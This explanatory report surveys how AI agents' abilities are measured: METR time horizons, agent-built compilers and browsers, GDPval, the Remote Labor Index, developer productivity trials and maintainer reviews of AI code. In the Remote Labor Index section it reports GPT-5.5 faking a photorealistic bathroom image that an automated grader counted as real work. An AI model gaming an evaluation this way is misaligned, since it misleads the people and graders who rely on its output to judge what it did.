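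The weakness may come partly from how developers train models. In *reinforcement learning*, a model makes many attempts at a problem, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful ones. This is easy to apply to checkable tasks but much harder for choosing a research direction, because people may disagree about what success means and may have to wait months for a result.

Designing an evaluation has some of the same difficulties. A program can confirm that the files load and the scoring code runs, but not that the evaluation covers an important ability, that existing tests don't already measure that ability, or that a good score would mean what the designer thinks it means. Even people who build benchmarks often get these wrong, so designing one is a demanding test of judgement.

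It is also hard to know how far the models were from succeeding. If METR's staff rated ten designs and found none useful, the models' true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at the usual 95% confidence level. After 100 useless designs, that upper limit would be 3%. A strict threshold can hide progress, since a model whose designs go from absurd to nearly good enough still scores zero. Ratings on a scale would show that improvement.

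The result also needs a human comparison, because METR's researchers know which evaluations their organisation needs and which ideas have already failed. A model or an outside expert may lack that knowledge and propose something sensible that METR can't use. If outside experts given the same instructions also produced nothing useful, the test would mainly show how much working at METR helps. If half of their designs were useful, the models' failure would be much stronger evidence of poor judgement.

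The philosophy test includes a comparison with people, but philosophy has no answer key. Testers usually deal with this by measuring how closely one person's scores match those of the others. Suppose a typical expert's scores have a correlation of 0.6 with the average of the other experts' scores, and a model's scores have a correlation of 0.5. The model is slightly worse than a typical expert by this measure. Comparing it with a perfect correlation of 1 would greatly exaggerate the gap, because the experts don't reach 1 either.

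This approach rewards agreement with a particular group of experts, so a model that spots a flaw they all missed would lose points. Once testers have stored the experts' scores, a program can mark any number of attempts against them, so developers can train models to match those scores. A later improvement might come from learning the experts' preferences rather than from better judgement. New evaluation designs are harder to train for because people have to assess each one, which also makes them expensive to use for tracking progress.

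Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who will soon join the University of California, Berkeley, welcomed METR's move towards more creative evaluations. He told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks, and that a fuller understanding would take much more work.

### Large software projects as evidence

Some developers have given agents a single very large project instead of a benchmark. In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, reported that 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 had written a compiler, a program that turns C code into instructions for a processor. The work took about two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000. The compiler was 100,000 lines long and could compile Linux, the core of a widely used operating system, for three types of processor.

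Carlini didn't have to write most of the specification, because C has a published standard and other programmers had already built large collections of test programs with known results. He could also locate errors using GCC, an established compiler. He compiled most of the Linux files with GCC and the rest with the agents' compiler, so if Linux failed, the error was probably in the files the agents' compiler had produced.

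The agents' compiler passed about 99% of the tests in most of the collections. It still needed GCC for a small part of the code that starts Linux on PC processors, and the programs it produced were slower than those GCC produced with all optimisations turned off. New features also frequently broke old ones, which is a sign that this was one long task, in which an agent has to keep earlier work intact, rather than many independent short ones.

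The evidence for an agent-built browser was weaker. In January 2026 Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, reported that agents had written a web browser from scratch in close to a week, with more than a million lines of code. Web standards describe in detail how a browser should behave, so the agents had a specification. But the line count doesn't measure how much of the code worked, and Cursor's announcement relied on screenshots of web pages rather than results from a standard set of tests. Programmers who downloaded the code found that it didn't compile at first, and that it used existing libraries for some basic parts, such as reading HTML.

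A *port*, which rewrites an existing program in another language, has an even fuller specification. The July 2026 port moved Bun, a program for running JavaScript, to the language Rust. The existing version already defined what the new one should do, so a tester can give both the same input and compare the results. The original designers had to decide which features Bun should have and how they should behave, but a port mostly reuses those decisions.

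Projects like these show that agents can sometimes complete projects much longer than their time horizons. A person would probably need months to write Carlini's compiler, though nobody has timed this. METR put the time horizon of the model that wrote it at 12 hours. Both results can hold because a horizon is based on average success across many tasks, and Carlini reported one project. He also built a harness suited to that project, with tests that showed the agents what to fix next.

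Suppose such a project takes a person 1,000 hours. If METR's curve for Opus 4.6 held that far beyond METR's longest tasks, the model would succeed about 6% of the time. Thirty teams attempting similar projects could then expect about two successes in total. The successful teams would be the most likely to publish, and readers might conclude that agents can do such projects reliably. To estimate a success rate, researchers need to know how many projects people started, including those they abandoned.

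The choice of project also matters. Public code for compilers and browsers is plentiful, so a model may have learned how others solved many of the same problems. Carlini's agents had no internet access, so they couldn't look up solutions, but they still had what they had learned in training. An agent building a new product for customers who haven't decided what they want would have neither familiar examples nor a ready-made set of tests.

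### Whether the gap is closing

METR's original study provides the most encouraging evidence about messier work. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 features that make real work difficult, such as irreversible mistakes and surroundings that change even when the agent does nothing. Models did worse on the messier tasks, but their success rose at a similar rate on messier and cleaner ones. If this pattern continued, models would eventually do as well on messier tasks as they do now on cleaner ones.

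However, none of these tasks was very messy. They averaged 3.2 of the 16 features and none had more than 8, while Kwa and colleagues thought writing a good research paper would have 9 to 15. And a program scored every task. The study is therefore good evidence that progress isn't limited to the tidiest programming tasks, but much weaker evidence about research decisions that only people can assess.

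Naam thinks the gap is large and growing, and points to records from inside AI companies that show much shorter horizons. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) also reports a gap, which appeared when Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work. None of the models, including the two with the highest ECI scores, met Epoch AI's standard for an employee.

OpenAI's researchers still credit people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, according to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Those working on safety and later stages of training credited people with all of the main ideas. But some working on the first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, said they had developed certain solutions jointly with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and one said the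 agent had suggested important ideas. Another thought he was still better at recognising which ideas deserve attention but was not at all sure that this would last.

These are the impressions of people who build and sell the models, and a researcher may find it hard to say who had an idea after a long exchange with an agent. Still, the impressions suggest that the boundary isn't fixed, because even an enthusiastic researcher would have less reason to credit an agent with an important idea if agents never contributed any.

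Whether a program can check the answer probably explains only part of the gap. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents working alone succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users. Yet a program can check much of that code, at least for correct output and speed. Training on problems with checkable answers evidently doesn't make models good at every task that a program can check.

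The LessWrong post *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* used METR's records of agents' runs to test several other explanations for why agents do much better at some tasks than others. It found little or no support for any of them, which it attributes mostly to the limits of the data and the analysis. That seems right, since METR's tasks are all scored automatically and so can't show how agents do on tasks that aren't. But the result is also a modest reason to doubt that one easily measured property separates the tasks that agents can do from those they can't.

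People who debate whether the gap is closing may also mean different things by "the gap". If horizons on judgement tasks were a tenth as long as on checkable ones, and both doubled every 3.6 months, the ratio would never change, but judgement tasks would always be only a year behind. If horizons on judgement tasks instead doubled every seven months, they would grow more than threefold in a year but still fall further behind, because horizons on checkable tasks would grow tenfold.

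The evidence that models are currently worse at judgement is fairly strong, because METR's tests, Epoch AI's trial and the reports from OpenAI's staff all support it. The evidence on whether they are catching up is much weaker. METR could learn more by giving the same judgement tasks to older models and asking its staff to rate the results on a scale, without telling them which model produced each one. METR could then see a trend without waiting for new models, although the ratings would still reflect what its staff consider good work.

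## Measuring long tasks in other fields and other units

METR's tasks are mostly about software, so its time horizons can't show how AI is progressing at design, driving or office work. Some researchers have estimated how long tasks in other fields take people. Others have measured the steps an agent completes, the money it saves, or the share of its finished work that experts would accept, instead of time.

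### Human time in other fields

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimated horizons on nine existing benchmarks without running new tests. For benchmarks that published separate scores for easier and harder questions, METR could fit its usual curve. For benchmarks that published only an overall percentage, METR assumed a slope of 0.6, the average on its own tasks, and found the horizon that would produce that percentage.

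This shortcut works best in the middle of a benchmark's range. Suppose half of the tasks take people 10 minutes and half take 160 minutes, and a model solves 60% of them. Its horizon is 77 minutes with a slope of 0.6 and 111 minutes with a slope of 0.3. If the model solves 90%, the same two slopes give horizons of 15 and 148 hours.

Many of the human times were also rough. For MATH, a set of school-competition problems, METR's Thomas Kwa timed himself on 28 questions and got 24 right. For some programming puzzles, he used the times he remembered from preparing for job interviews.

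In science questions, mathematics contests and programming, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, doubling every two to six months. METR's own software tasks fell in the middle of this group. Horizons for operating a computer through its screen or web pages were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing at a similar rate. A fiftyfold gap is 5.6 doublings, so at four months per doubling, computer use was about two years behind.

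The gap may partly reflect a narrow weakness in using the mouse. The OSWorld paper, which introduced one of the two computer-use benchmarks, found inaccurate clicks in more than 75% of the failures it sampled. METR doubts that this explains the equally poor results on the other benchmark, WebArena, where agents can read a web page's underlying structure.

Self-driving improved much more slowly. The driving time at which half of drives with Tesla's system would have had a takeover doubled about every 20 months. METR estimated this by converting the average distance the system covered before the driver had to take over into driving time, then multiplying by ln 2 (about 0.69). But drivers may switch the system on only where they expect it to work, and METR thinks Waymo is probably far ahead of Tesla.

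For some tests, METR couldn't calculate a meaningful horizon because longer tasks weren't much harder. It left out a benchmark if, for most models, doubling the task's length raised the odds of failure by less than 28%. In one such case, questions about videos, Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% correctly for videos under two minutes and 67% for videos of 30 to 60 minutes. Extending that decline would give a horizon of over 1,000 minutes of video. But a question about an hour-long film may depend on only a few moments, which a person can skip to.

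Price was no better as a substitute for time. On SWE-Lancer, a set of paid freelance programming jobs, METR found no significant link between a job's price and o1's chance of completing it. On GPQA Diamond, the doctoral-level science questions, the time people needed to answer predicted the results of weaker models but not of the strongest ones, which did almost as well on questions that took people longer as on quick ones.

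Nguyen and Fithian recommend that anyone who reports a time horizon also publish a chart of each task's human time against its estimated difficulty for AI. Readers could then see whether longer tasks are harder for AI, and over what range.

### Workers' ratings of everyday tasks

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) tested the link between task length and success on a much wider range of work. They started from O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of the tasks in each occupation, and kept the tasks for which GPT-4 estimated that a language model could save at least 10% of the time. Their data cover 12,078 examples of 6,648 tasks. Five models from a pool of 41 answered each example, and people with experience of the work said how long it takes and rated the answers from 1 to 9. A rating of 7 or more meant that a manager would accept the answer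 without edits.

Across all models, 60% of answers reached that level, about 50% were at least as good as an average worker's, and 27% were better.

Mertens and colleagues found that success rates fell only slightly as tasks got longer. If a model succeeds on 60% of tasks of one length, their fitted curve predicts 53% on tasks ten times as long. In 11 of the 22 occupation groups they studied, they couldn't detect any fall. When they fitted the same kind of curve to METR's data, the drop was much steeper, equivalent to going from 60% to 34% for the same increase in length.

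The length of task that the best models could do at a fixed success rate doubled every 2.7 months, faster than in METR's long-run trend. This doubling time is misleading because the curve of success rate against task length is flat, as it is for METR's tasks of 2 to 30 minutes, so even a small improvement lengthens the horizon a lot. With a slope as steep as the one in METR's data, the same improvement would have given a doubling time of almost 11 months.

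Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to report the yearly rise in success rates, which was about 8 to 10 percentage points. Their time horizons also depend heavily on the success rate chosen. The best models of spring 2024 reached 60% on tasks that take people an hour and a half, but even the best models of late 2025 reached 80% only on tasks that take people about five minutes or less.

The results may differ from METR's because the kind of work differs, as METR's software tasks are relatively deterministic. That can't fully explain the difference, because the curve for computer and mathematical occupations was nearly as flat as the overall one. Random errors in the reported times would also flatten the curve, but Mertens and colleagues calculate that people would typically have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5 to account for the flatness.

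The test format probably matters too. Each prompt contained all the information the model needed, and models had to answer in at most 700 words. A person may spend much of a 20-hour task finding information, opening files and asking colleagues. If the prompt removes that work but the recorded time still includes it, long tasks will look easier for AI than they are. The study is good evidence that task length matters little for a single written answer, but it can't show whether an agent would keep track of a task through hundreds of actions.

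### Counting completed steps

Pass-or-fail scoring gives an agent zero on a long task whether it got nowhere or almost finished. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, avoids this by dividing a simulated attack on a company network into 32 steps and counting how many each agent completes.

With a limit of 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 of the 32 steps and Claude Opus 4.6 completed 9.8. With a higher limit, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22. Mythos was the first model to complete all 32, which it did in 3 of 10 runs. If only completed runs counted, GPT-4o and Opus 4.6 would both score zero.

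An average can also hide differences between runs. Mythos's 10 runs completed about 220 steps in total. Three of them completed all 32 steps, which accounts for 96, so the other seven must have averaged about 18.

Steps aren't equally hard, either. The best single run before Mythos completed 22 of the 32 steps (69%), but the Institute estimated that those 22 steps would take an expert only about 6 of the 14 hours needed for the whole exercise (43%). The simulation also had no defenders trying to stop the agent, so completing it doesn't show that a model could do the same on a well-protected network.

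The Institute separately estimates the growth in the length of cyber tasks that models can complete with an 80% success rate, measuring length by how long the tasks take people. It put the doubling time at 8 months in November 2025 and at 4.7 months in February 2026. Both figures estimate a trend over a longer period, so they don't mean that the pace nearly doubled in three months. By May, Mythos and GPT-5.5 were above both trend lines.

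Partial credit can also distinguish models that pass about the same number of tasks. Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* reports both figures for 122 professional tasks:

| Model | Tasks passed | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 45.9% | 77.4% |
| Kimi 3.1 Pro | 43.4% | 74.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 71.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.6% | 73.1% |

Opus 5.5 passed one more task than Astra, but Astra had the higher average score. If a pass means full marks, Gemini averaged 58% on the tasks it failed. That suggests many of its failures were partial successes, though a client may not be able to use a partly correct report. Partial credit is therefore most useful for spotting improvement early, while the pass rate is closer to measuring work a customer would pay for.

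### Comparing what money buys

Measuring tasks in steps or human time leaves out what an agent costs to run. In July 2026, METR (2026) proposed the *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement on a problem. The agent achieves more on smaller budgets, and the person achieves more on larger ones.

The two curves cross because agents tend to make quick gains and then stop finding new ones. Otherwise, an agent that beat a person on a $1,000 budget could be run twice to beat the person on $2,000 as well. METR suggests that agents can find only certain kinds of improvement, so a second run mostly finds the same ones.

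METR tried the method on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as possible on eight graphics processors. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contributors set 82 records, cutting the time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR explained in an earlier note (2026) that such a contest suits cost comparisons because its long history can be used to estimate roughly how much human effort each gain took.

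To estimate that effort, METR interviewed two leading contributors about six of their records. The six took about 140 hours in total and made training 9.8% faster, or roughly 14 hours per 1%. A language model that examined the code for all the records estimated 10 hours per 1%. Because the model had underestimated the hours for the six known cases, METR multiplied its estimates by 1.58, which gives about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounded to $2,500.

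METR then had six models try to improve on a March 2026 record of 85.56 seconds. Each run could spend up to $10,000 over five days. Experiments used 70–90% of the money, and METR thinks a more efficient harness would cost much less. Claude Opus 4.8 achieved a speed-up of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 about 1%. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 appeared to make progress, but their gains disappeared when METR reran the final versions.

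Opus 4.8's expenditure horizon was $3,300. At $2,500 for each 1% gain, a person would be expected to gain about 1.3% for that money, the same as the agent. Spending the rest of the $10,000 raised the agent's total to only about 1.5%, while a person would be expected to reach 4%. GPT-5.5's horizon was $2,300. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 had horizons of zero because they never produced a real gain.

A sensible buyer would stop paying for the agent before the horizon, once another dollar spent on the agent buys less than a dollar spent on a person. Some of the agents' gains were also less valuable than they looked. The contest's maintainer praised GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data but would have rejected changes that worked only at the exact accuracy target. He would have accepted about 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's.

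The result depends heavily on the human cost:

| Human cost of a 1% speed-up | Claude Opus 4.8's horizon | GPT-5.5's horizon |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

A tenfold change in the human cost changes Opus 4.8's horizon 120-fold, and at the lowest cost GPT-5.5 is ahead. The true cost could easily be higher than $2,500. One contributor estimated that he had also spent about 500 hours thinking and talking about ideas, which METR didn't count. That is about 28 hours for each of his 18 records, more than the average of 24 hours the two contributors reported working on each record.

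The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* points out that METR didn't test Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5, so the figures were already out of date for the best models. The method also requires a problem on which people make steady progress and a program can score the results cheaply, which excludes most office work. If agents no longer run out of ideas before people do, the curves may no longer cross, and METR would have to report directly what a 1% improvement by an agent costs.

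### Asking experts to judge finished work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to ordinary office work. Its 1,320 tasks cover 44 occupations, such as nursing, law and accounting, and take an expert seven hours on average. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks based on their own work. For a public subset of 220 tasks, other experts compared the models' work with a professional's without being told which was which, although a model's style sometimes gave it away.

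At launch, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with 47.6% of its work rated as good as or better than the professional's. OpenAI later reported 70.9% for GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

Expert grading is slow and only moderately consistent. Each model attempted each task three times, and three experts graded every attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. Each comparison takes over an hour, so grading them separately would take one person about a year of full-time work. Experts agreed with one another on 71% of comparisons. OpenAI's automated grader agreed with them on 66%, but Patwardhan and colleagues don't consider it a full replacement for experts.

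*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), from the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, uses whole projects instead of tasks. Its 240 freelance projects came mostly from people who work through the website Upwork, and include architectural drawings, animated advertisements, product designs and video games. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. The average time was higher, at 28.9 hours, because a few projects took over 100 hours.

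Three evaluators compare the agent's files with the freelancer's and decide by majority vote whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least equal in standard. The share of projects that pass is called the *automation rate*, and the best agent at launch, Manus, reached 2.5%. Its share of the available money was lower, at $1,720 of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%, because it completed mostly cheaper projects.

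Nearly every agent failed nearly every project, so the automation rate barely distinguished them. Evaluators therefore compared pairs of agents and judged which came closer to satisfying the client. These comparisons gave each agent an Elo rating, with the human standard set at 1,000. Manus scored 509 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 411, so the ratings showed measurable differences even on unfinished projects.

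Scores then rose quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 in July 2026. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, gave the score as 16.1%, a difference of less than one project. Claude Fable 5.2 led the 10 November leaderboard with 41.3%, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 21.3% and GPT-6 Astra with 20.8%, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026).

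The record has doubled about every three months since October 2025, but part of the rise may come from the test's set-up. By July, agents had professional design software, up to 24 hours per project and a second agent that criticised drafts until they improved. The Center budgeted $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the other models because Fable 5's tokens cost more.

The Center also tried replacing its human evaluators with an AI agent. The Center adjusted the agent until it gave older models the right overall score, but the agent then scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, while people had scored it at 6.3%. GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a photorealistic picture of a bathroom, and an evaluator could catch this only by opening the crude 3D model beside it. The agent still ranked the models almost correctly, so it may be useful for comparing them, but it can't measure how much work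 they can do.

When the Center tried to calculate time horizons from these projects, it found that agents were no less successful on projects that took humans longer, and some models were slightly more successful. This agrees with what Mertens and colleagues found, although these agents had to produce complete files instead of short answers. Agents still can't transcribe a tune well, which a skilled musician can do quickly, but they can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours.

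### Why two tests of paid work disagree

In October 2025, the best score was 47.6% on GDPval and 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index. GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were tested on both, and none scored above 2.5% on the Remote Labor Index, so better models on GDPval can't explain the gap. Longer projects in the Remote Labor Index were no harder for agents than shorter ones, so length probably doesn't explain it either.

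A more likely reason is that the two benchmarks contain different kinds of work. GDPval consists largely of documents, spreadsheets and presentations, which language models handle fairly well. The Remote Labor Index has much more 3D design, animation and video, where an agent has to operate specialised software and check the result by eye. It also excludes some work that suits agents, such as programming the parts of a website that users don't see, because evaluators couldn't inspect it easily.

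Success rates also depend on the unit of work. A freelance project often consists of several files that must agree with one another, such as a floor plan and three views of the same house. If failures are independent, an agent that gets half of the parts right will complete about 3% of five-part projects.

Evaluators also apply different standards in the two tests. In GDPval, they choose the better piece of work, so a flawed answer can beat a professional's poor one. In the Remote Labor Index, they must also judge whether a client would accept the work, and one corrupted file can be enough to fail it.

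Neither percentage is the share of a job that AI can take over. Brand and Burnham (2026) note in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in both tests are well defined and relatively self-contained. Neither test requires an agent to question a client who doesn't know what they want, or to work in a team. Patwardhan and colleagues found that models did worse on GDPval when the instructions included less background.

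| Method | Unit | Fields covered | Cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's cross-domain comparison | Human time | Science questions, mathematics, programming, computer use, driving, video | Low, since it uses published scores | Many human times are guesses, and longer tasks aren't always harder |
| Mertens and colleagues | Share of answers a manager would accept | Text-based tasks in most US occupations | High: over 60,000 ratings by workers | Short written answers with all the information supplied |
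| UK AI Security Institute's network exercise | Steps completed, out of 32 | Cybersecurity | High to build, low to score | Steps differ in difficulty |
| METR's expenditure horizon | Dollars | Problems with a steadily improving score; so far only NanoGPT | Up to $10,000 per run | Very sensitive to the estimated cost of human work |
| GDPval | Share of work rated as good as or better than a professional's | 44 office and professional occupations | High: over an hour of expert time per comparison | Precisely specified tasks; experts often disagree |
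| Remote Labor Index | Share of projects a client would accept | 23 kinds of freelance work, especially design and media | Up to $36,000 to run Fable 5, plus about 140 hours of evaluators' time | No contact with clients; partial successes count as failures |

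## How test results compare with real work

The Remote Labor Index uses projects that people were once paid to do, but agents attempt them as a test rather than for a client. To find out how AI changes real work, researchers have to study people who use it on the job. The most reliable method is a randomized trial, in which researchers randomly decide which tasks a person may use AI for. Any large difference between the two groups of tasks is then probably due to AI.

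### Timing developers with and without AI

In early 2025, METR ran a trial in which 16 experienced developers worked on 246 issues, such as bug reports and feature requests, in open-source projects they already knew well. They took 19% longer when they could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39%. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore* attributes the slowdown to the time developers spent finding and fixing errors, steering the AI and waiting for it.

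Those tools are long out of date, so the 19% figure is weak evidence about AI in late 2026. The trial is still a good reason to distrust self-reports, because people who had just done the work were wrong about whether AI had helped them.

METR (2026) reports results from a second trial, begun in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The Next Web therefore overstates the problem when it writes that METR couldn't repeat the trial because developers refused to take part. The ten developers who had also been in the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so both intervals include zero.

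METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because they leave out some tasks that developers didn't want to do without AI. Developers had to submit each task before learning whether they could use AI for it, and 30% to 50% of them said they had held some back for this reason. One said he avoided submitting issues that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take him 20.

Leaving out a few such tasks can hide a large effect. Suppose a developer has eight tasks that take 5 hours each with or without AI, and two that each take 20 hours without it and 2 hours with it. AI cuts the total by 45%, from 80 hours to 44. If the developer submits only the eight 5-hour tasks, the trial will show no saving.

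Other developers refused to join or stay, so the trial is also missing some of the people who expect the most from AI. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made refusing easier, so their reluctance is only partly evidence of how useful the tools are.

Two other problems tend to hide a speed-up. Some developers were less likely to finish a task when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they gave up on the slowest tasks, the recorded time without AI is too short. Others worked on something else while an agent was running and found it hard to say how long the first task had taken. If they counted the waiting, the recorded time with AI is too long.

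METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably a lower limit on the time saved. But developers also said that AI had changed which tasks they took on and how good the finished work was, so a saving in hours may not bring an equal gain in value. In its progress report from the same winter, METR says that recent models speed developers up materially, but in the full update it calls its data "only very weak evidence" for how much.

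A better design would also have drawbacks. METR could randomly assign each developer to use AI for all tasks or for none. Developers could then no longer hold back individual tasks, but more of them would refuse to join, and the trial would be less able to detect an effect. METR could instead give everyone the same fixed tasks, but it would lose the main strength of its first trial, which was that developers did their own work.

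### What reviewers reject

Saving time is less useful if the quality of the work falls. The most careful evidence on quality is METR's study of SWE-bench Verified. In that study, project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the benchmark's tests.

Two of the four maintainers came from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, and one each from Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed changes on GitHub, as they normally would, and gave a main reason for each rejection. They accepted only 68% of the 47 human-written changes included in the review, so METR counted 68% as a perfect score and divided every model's acceptance rate by it. After this adjustment, the models still scored an average of 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the automated tests.

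The reasons for rejection fell into three main groups. Some changes passed the tests but didn't fix the reported problem. Some broke other code. Others worked but were badly written, for example too long or inconsistent with the project's standards.

The reasons that work fell short changed from model to model, which a pass rate doesn't show. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more basic faults in its passing work. With Claude Opus 4, many attempts that would previously have failed the tests failed only on quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality. GPT-5 passed the tests about as often as the Claude models of its time, but its code was considerably worse.

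Maintainers can be fussy about details, so METR also tried a lower standard, counting a change as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. About 85% of the human-written changes met that standard. The models' scores were still only about half their test scores, so fussiness over the last details can't be the main reason for the gap.

METR told maintainers to overlook missing tests, which a project would normally require, and this favoured the models. However, a maintainer might have recognised a change that the project had already adopted, which would favour the human-written changes. The models had only one attempt, and a round of comments might have fixed many of their changes, so the study can't support the claim in The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* that the rejected changes would "never"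 get merged.

METR also calculated two time horizons for each model, using the developers' estimates of how long each repair takes:

| Model | 50% horizon by automated tests | 50% horizon by maintainers' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 min | 2 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 min | 6 min |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 min | 4 min |
| GPT-5 | 39 min | 2 min |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 min | 8 min |

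Because of the curve's slope, Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon falls to about a sixth even though its acceptance rate falls much less. Sonnet 4.5 passed the tests on 63 of 95 issues, or 66%. If maintainers accepted half of those changes, its success rate would be 33%, and its log-odds would fall by about 1.4. The slope is 0.6 per doubling of task length, so that drop equals 2.3 doublings and would cut the horizon to about a fifth.

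Part of this drop may come from the maintainers' inconsistency, because METR seems to have fitted the horizons to the maintainers' raw decisions. If 68% is treated as a perfect score, 33% becomes 49%, and the horizon in this example is only 2.3 times shorter. METR also warns that most SWE-bench repairs are of similar length, so the horizon estimates rely on extrapolation. A stricter judge clearly shortens the horizon, but by how much is uncertain.

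It is much less clear whether the gap between test scores and maintainers' acceptance rates is growing. Acceptance rates rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5 points. Among only the models that were the best at their release, the difference was 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is no evidence either way.

### From more code to more products

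Studies of output cover many more people than METR's trials but are less controlled. In July 2026, He and colleagues reported that pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) had reached 2.09 times their baseline. In September 2026, MIT Sloan described a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which AI raised coding activity by as much as 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads.

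One reason a gain shrinks on its way to a release is that writing code is only part of the work. If coding takes a share *s* of the total time and AI makes it *k* times as fast, the whole process speeds up by a factor of

1/((1 − *s*) + *s*/*k*)

A rise of 180% means that *k* is 2.8. The formula gives 30% more releases if coding takes about 36% of the time. Even if AI wrote all the code instantly, the team could release only 56% more, because deciding what to build, reviewing and testing take up the other 64% of the time. The 36% figure is an illustration rather than an estimate of the real share, since 180% is the top of the range that Demirer and colleagues found.

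The formula assumes that people can move the time they save to the remaining work, but often they can't. Suppose a team writes 10 changes a week and its reviewers can check at most 13. With AI, the team writes 28 a week. It can now release 13, a 30% rise, while another 15 pile up unreviewed each week. Writing code even faster wouldn't increase releases until the team sped up its reviews.

More coding activity may also mean more attempts. A developer who tries three versions of a feature in an afternoon produces three times as much code but still releases one version. That version may be better than a single attempt would have been, but a count of releases won't show the improvement.

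In data like this, developers usually choose when to start using AI, and those who start early may be those whose projects were already growing. This bias would make the effect of AI look too large. But it can't easily explain why the gain in releases is so much smaller than the gain in coding, because both figures describe the same developers.

AI can also speed up work other than coding. OpenAI says several of its teams used to hold office hours to help researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell in 2026 as agents took over the troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding office hours. The number of experiments per active researcher also reached a record in August, although OpenAI's supply of computing power had grown too. OpenAI expects its researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on the work that is hardest to automate, and it expects that work to become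 the new bottleneck.

### Tasks inside AI companies

Since September 2026 OpenAI has also published success rates for the tasks its research staff give to coding agents. These tasks come from the staff's everyday use of agents, and nobody designs them or decides in advance how to score them. The staff include people who build infrastructure or manage projects as well as researchers.

For the September figures, an AI agent sorted the sessions, estimated how long each task would take a person, and judged whether the work had succeeded. OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain, so the success rates cover only tasks with enough evidence to judge the result. It also didn't plot groups with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. OpenAI calls such metrics "complex to develop and validate".

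The September figures also counted tasks on which people had helped. People intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range. The November update used a revised method and reports what agents did on their own. Their success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

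Agents' success depends on the kind of work at least as much as on its length. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that agents succeeded at 69% of communication tasks, 58% of analysis tasks and 43% of tasks that involved building research infrastructure. For narrower categories, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* reports success rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for creating the environments in which OpenAI trains and tests models.

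These differences make the trend hard to interpret, because people change what they ask for as agents improve. Suppose half of the tasks are monitoring training runs, where agents succeed 79% of the time, and half are writing code to run finished models, where they succeed 25% of the time. If monitoring grows to 70% of the tasks, the overall success rate rises from 52% to 63% with no improvement in the agents. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that changes in delegation may explain part of the rise.

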